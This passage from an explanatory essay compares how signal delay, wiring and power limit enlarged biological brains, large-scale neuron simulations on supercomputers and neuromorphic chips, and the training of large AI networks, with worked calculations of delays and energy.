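The third design follows the trend of living brains, with mostly short connections and some long ones. All its axons have ordinary thickness. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that in humans, long bundles deep in the white matter contain only about 2% of the fibres that connect parts of the same hemisphere, near or far. Each longer fibre takes up more room. If fibres 70 centimetres long filled a tenth of the enlarged brain's white matter, there would be roughly 100 billion of them, far more than the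 fast links between the modules.

Nearby regions would work together at about human speed, but the whole brain would need several seconds to settle on an answer. *Big Brains Needed*, a question on a forum for fiction writers about a giant brain in a vat, doubts that meaningful computation is possible once a signal takes more than a second to cross the brain. At 3.9 metres per second, a signal would take one second to cross a brain 3.9 metres wide, which would have the volume of about 24,000 human brains. The doubt is reasonable if signals must cross the full width at every step, but much weaker if most steps stay local, as in Sandberg's account of a planet-sized mind.

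If each global step takes ten exchanges, this brain could take about 23,000 steps a day, and a human brain about six times as many. The larger brain would outperform a human brain only if each of its steps did more than six times as much useful work, or if it could solve problems that no number of human steps would solve. With 480 times our grey matter, either seems possible, but nobody has evidence of how much more useful a step becomes as more tissue takes part.

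Such a brain would be best suited to tasks where a good answer matters more than a quick one, such as finding a unifying theory or planning a project over decades. Unlike the linked modules, its very large regions could share detailed information without first reducing it to a short message. It might therefore hold a single idea too large for one person, which a group of people cannot do no matter how long they talk.

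Any reply that needed the whole brain would take several seconds, so the brain would be poor at debate, negotiation or emergencies. Individual regions could handle ordinary conversation, but they might produce replies that the whole brain would have rejected. Local activity would also have to last until distant signals arrived. People can keep a telephone number in mind for several seconds, so neurons can evidently sustain activity that long, though perhaps not over so much tissue.

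A brain could also combine the second and third designs. If fast fibres took up 5% of the slow brain's volume, any region could send a short alarm or timing signal to any other within about 27 milliseconds, while detailed information followed on thin axons.

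## Brain-like networks on computer hardware

In a brain a thousand times the size of ours, a signal on an ordinary axon would take about a third of a second to travel the 1.35 metres from one side to the other. Light in a glass fibre covers that distance in 7 billionths of a second. A transistor switches in well under a billionth of a second, while a synapse takes about a thousandth of a second. If slow axons and slow synapses were the only obstacles, electronic networks could grow until their mass or the speed of light stopped them. Engineers have now built networks large enough to show which other limits they reach first. Some of these networks simulate the firing of neurons, and others are the artificial neural networks used in AI.

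### Simulating neurons step by step

A supercomputer consists of thousands of computers, called nodes, connected by cables and switches. To simulate a brain, researchers divide the neurons among the nodes and advance time in small steps, often 0.1 milliseconds long. In each step, each node calculates its neurons' voltages, lists the neurons that fire, and sends the list to the nodes that hold the receiving neurons. Those nodes look up the synapses and add each signal to the right neuron's input. A neuron that missed a signal might not fire when it should. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, explain that neurons therefore have to wait for all the signals from one period before they can start the next.

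In November 2025, Japanese and American researchers presented a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with more than 158,000 nodes. The simulation has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the website of Neulite, the program they used. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo reports that it covers 86 connected brain regions. The model divides each neuron into hundreds of parts, which takes far more computing than treating it as a single point. GeekWire reports that each second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds to simulate. Fugaku uses about 30 megawatts at full load, so a simulated second could take 960 million joules, enough to power a human brain for a year and a half. The model leaves out learning and neuromodulators. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle, one of the project's leaders, cautions that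 running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated about as many neurons as a human brain has, running 86 billion simplified neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Memory was one of the main obstacles. The program saves space by recalculating a neuron's connections each time the neuron fires instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. Recalculating connections works only if synapses never change, so a network simulated this way cannot learn.

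Storing every synapse takes much more hardware. Hackaday's *The Challenges Of Simulating A Human Brain On A Supercomputer* (2026) describes an estimate that all of Leonardo Booster, a 6-megawatt Italian supercomputer, could hold about a tenth of the connections in the human cortex. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, calculate that 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses would fit on JUPITER, a newer machine in Germany. They also ran a much smaller model, of a macaque's visual cortex, on 32 graphics chips, and it ran about 15 times slower than real time.

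Ordinary computers spend much of their time moving data between processor and memory. Neuromorphic hardware imitates the brain by keeping the memory for synapses close to the circuits that act as neurons. The largest such system described in 2025 was Darwin Monkey, built from 960 chips at Zhejiang University. It supports over 2 billion neurons and typically uses 2,000 watts. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports over 100 billion synapses, only about 50 per neuron, whereas a typical real neuron has about 10,000. Even with so few connections, Darwin Monkey uses a microwatt per neuron, over 4,000 times as much as the human brain.

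Some commercial AI chips also place memory next to each processor. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, used four such chips to simulate the neurons beneath one square millimetre of cortex. The simulation ran 22.7 times faster than real time, a record for this widely used benchmark.

| System | Neurons | Synapses | Speed compared with real time | Power |
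|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square millimetre of cortex on four AI chips | 77,000 | 300 million | 22.7 times faster | 290 watts (chips only) |
| Macaque visual areas on 32 graphics chips | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 15 times slower | – |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Up to 32 times slower | About 30 megawatts |
| Darwin Monkey (capacity) | 2 billion | 100 billion | – | 2 kilowatts |
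| Human-sized network on LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | – | – |

### Waiting for the slowest node

Exchanging signals between nodes takes up much of the time in large simulations. Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel (2026), in *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks*, found that most of this time was spent waiting for the slowest node, whereas researchers had usually blamed the network between the nodes. They ran a simplified model of the macaque's visual cortex on 128 nodes, with about 130,000 neurons on each. It ran 22.7 times slower than real time, taking 2.27 milliseconds to simulate each 0.1-millisecond step. A node spent an average of 1.6 milliseconds of this on its own neurons. The remaining 30% went on exchanging signals and waiting, mostly for whichever node was slowest in that step. Adding nodes makes it more likely that at least one will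 be unusually slow.

The speed of light contributed almost nothing to this delay, since light travels about 450 kilometres through fibre in 2.27 milliseconds. Lober and colleagues reduced the waiting by simulating each cortical area on a single node. Slow axons helped, because signals between areas take at least 1 millisecond to arrive in the model, so the nodes needed to exchange them only every tenth step. Random differences in computing time between nodes partly average out over ten steps, so the nodes wait less for one another. The simulation then ran 15.7 times slower than real time instead of 22.7 times, and the share of time spent on waiting and exchange fell to about 17%.

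The LineShine simulation uses the same slack. Its signals take an average of 76 steps to reach their targets, so the program can send many of them early while the processors work on other things. This stops working if each node has too little to do. When the researchers doubled the number of nodes for a model of half the brain, from 9,216 to 18,432, it ran only about 1.5 times as fast. Adding AI chips slowed the simulation of the square millimetre of cortex, from a maximum of 22.7 times faster than real time on four chips to 15.6 times on eight. Both tests spread a fixed network over more hardware, so they show a limit on speed. A larger network would give the extra chips more work, and need not perform any worse.

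### What happens when the steps get faster

Neuroscientists would like simulations to run a hundred times faster than real time, to study learning that takes hours or days. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constructive community race* that the computer would then have to finish each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time in 1 microsecond (a millionth of a second). A message between nodes takes 0.5 to 5 microseconds, depending on the age of the network. Graphics chips also need at least 2.5 microseconds to start each piece of work. One common program starts four in every step, which alone limits it to about ten times real time.

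BrainScaleS, a neuromorphic system from Heidelberg, avoids much of this overhead by giving each neuron its own electronic circuit. It runs 10,000 times faster than real time, but only a reduced version of the square millimetre of cortex fits on it, partly because of its wiring. Schöfmann and colleagues note that each neuron circuit in its successor, BrainScaleS-2, can receive 256 connections, while neurons in the full model average 3,880. They calculate that the full model would need more than 2,000 of the newer chips.

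Light delay starts to matter at such speeds. Suppose a machine copies the human brain, including the 25 milliseconds that a typical signal takes to cross between the hemispheres. If it runs at human speed, the two halves could be up to

200,000 km/s × 0.025 s = 5,000 km

apart, because light in fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second. The distance shrinks as the speed rises, to 50 kilometres at a hundred times human speed and 500 metres at 10,000 times. These are upper limits, because switches and processors would use up some of the time. Neurons that exchange signals faster than this in the brain would have to be much closer together in the machine.

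### Why each step of AI training has to wait

The networks behind current AI are similar in structure to the brain, though they do not imitate its timing. They consist of many simple units arranged in layers. Numbers called parameters set how strongly each unit affects others, much as the strengths of synapses do in a brain. Training adjusts these parameters over many steps.

In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the network and receive different examples. Each group passes its examples forward through the layers to produce an output, measures the error, and works backward to calculate how each parameter should change. The groups then average their changes and apply the result, which keeps the copies identical. The next step depends on the updated parameters, so a group that finishes early has to wait for the others.

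Chips within each group also wait for one another. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) describes four main ways to divide the work, one of which is copying the whole network. Engineers can also split a single layer across several chips, which must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. They can put successive layers on different chips, so later layers wait for earlier ones. Or they can put specialised parts of the network, called experts, on different chips and send each piece of text to the experts it needs. Large runs usually combine several of these methods.

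Each exchange takes longer than light would take to cover the distance. The sending chip must fetch the data from memory and prepare the message, and every switch on the way must read the address and pass the message on. If several messages need the same cable, some have to wait. On LineShine, one hop through the network takes 1.07 microseconds, long enough for light to travel more than 200 metres through fibre.

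For large messages, the capacity of the cables matters more than these fixed delays. Suppose two sites 1,000 kilometres apart train copies of a network with a trillion parameters, stored in 2 bytes each. Light in a cable takes 5 milliseconds to travel between the sites. A connection that carries 10 trillion bits per second would take 1.6 seconds to send a full set of parameter changes, more than 300 times as long. If the sites exchanged changes only once every hundred steps, this delay would be unimportant, but their copies would become more different between exchanges, and the network might learn less from each step.

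### How large a training run can be

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* estimates how large training runs could get with 2024 methods and chips such as Nvidia's H100. In runs above about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, chips would spend more time waiting for data. At about 10³¹ operations, training would reach a "latency wall", where the fixed delays of each step make larger runs infeasible.

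A rough calculation shows how delays of a few microseconds can have such an effect. Assume that training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and that the network sees 20 tokens per parameter. A run of 10³¹ operations then trains about 290 trillion parameters on 5.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Engineers cannot put all of these into a few enormous steps, because beyond some number of examples per step, extra ones barely improve the result. With 4 million tokens per step, the run needs 1.4 billion steps. To finish in 90 days, each step can take only

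7.8 million seconds / 1.4 billion ≈ 5.4 milliseconds

In a network of 120 layers, the calculation passes through every layer once forward and once backward. This leaves about 22 microseconds for each pass through a layer to read the parameters, do the arithmetic and combine results from many chips. A few hops of 1 microsecond each take a noticeable part of that time. Light would take only 1.5 microseconds to cross a data centre 300 metres wide.

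The wall is a limit on how much training fits into a given time. Under these assumptions, a run twice as long could include twice as many steps and four times as many operations. Larger batches of examples, fewer layers, or faster connections would also raise the limit, and according to the analysis, new techniques and hardware could too. At the wall, the network would have about three times as many parameters as the LineShine model has synapses. Parameters and synapses are not equivalent, but the comparison suggests that communication delay does not limit artificial networks to the size of the human brain.

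### Delay ratios of real machines

The table gives Sandberg's delay ratio for three sizes of machine. This ratio is the number of steps a part can complete while a signal crosses the system. The calculation uses a signal speed of 200,000 kilometres per second everywhere and omits delays from switches and queues. Signals travel more slowly than this in the wires on a chip, so the chip's real ratio is higher.

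| Step | Duration | Chip (3 cm) | Data centre (300 m) | Two sites (1,000 km apart) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycle of a processor | 0.5 nanoseconds | 0.3 | 3,000 | 10 million |
| Brain simulation at 100 times real time | 1 microsecond | under 0.001 | 1.5 | 5,000 |
| Brain simulation at real time | 100 microseconds | under 0.001 | 0.015 | 50 |
| Training step at the 10³¹ limit | 5.4 milliseconds | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.9 |
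| Slow training step | 10 seconds | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

A data centre's ratio is 3,000 if a step is one clock cycle, yet data centres work well because a processor does most of its work on data it already has. The ratio is more informative if a step is the time between exchanges that involve the whole machine. For two sites that exchange data every 10 seconds, the light delay is negligible. If they had to exchange data every 5.4 milliseconds, a one-way signal would take up almost the entire step, leaving too little time for a reply.

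### Whether a human-sized ceiling applies to machines

The size limits calculated for the human brain by Hofman and by Cochrane and colleagues depend on the space taken up by white matter, thick axons and blood vessels. These constraints don't apply to electronics in the same form. Senk and colleagues point out that electronic parts are so small and fast that many connections can share one wire by taking turns, whereas each axon carries the pulses of only one neuron.

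The abilities of AI systems also count against a general limit on intelligence at human brain size. Lober and colleagues cite evidence that large artificial networks can do kinds of tasks that small ones cannot. AI systems have also proved mathematical results that specialists had failed to prove for decades, so at least some intellectual work can go beyond the human level on other hardware. This is weak evidence about larger biological brains, because AI systems differ from people in much more than size. They learn by a different method and from far more text than anyone could read, and thousands of copies can work on a problem at once.

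Replacing neurons with chips also gives up one of biology's main advantages, its low energy use. BrainScaleS uses about 12 billionths of a joule each time a signal reaches a synapse, which is 16,000 to 630,000 times as much as a real brain uses, according to figures quoted by Senk and colleagues. The four AI chips use slightly more, about 13 billionths. At 13 billionths of a joule per signal, a network of 100 trillion synapses that each received one signal a second would use 1.3 megawatts, compared with the human brain's 20 watts. A network a thousand times larger would need 1.3 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, while a living brain enlarged by the same factor would need 20 kilowatts.

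Power supply also limits AI training. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second and uses up to 700 watts. Completing a training run of 10²⁸ operations in 90 days would take about 1.3 million of these chips running at full speed, using 0.9 gigawatts. A run of 10³¹ operations would take 1.3 billion chips and 900 gigawatts, nearly twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. Chips would have to be hundreds of times more efficient for a few large power stations to supply the larger run.

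An H100 chip fits in a hand but gives off 35 times as much heat as a human brain, so engineers have to space chips apart to make room for cooling and power cables. If each gigawatt of computers and cooling took up a square kilometre, the 900-gigawatt machine would be 30 kilometres wide. Light in fibre would take 150 microseconds to cross it, about 3% of a 5.4-millisecond step. Chips that share a layer have only 22 microseconds for each pass, so they would have to be close together. But the machine could average its changes across all 30 kilometres in every step if its cables could carry the data and someone could supply the electricity.
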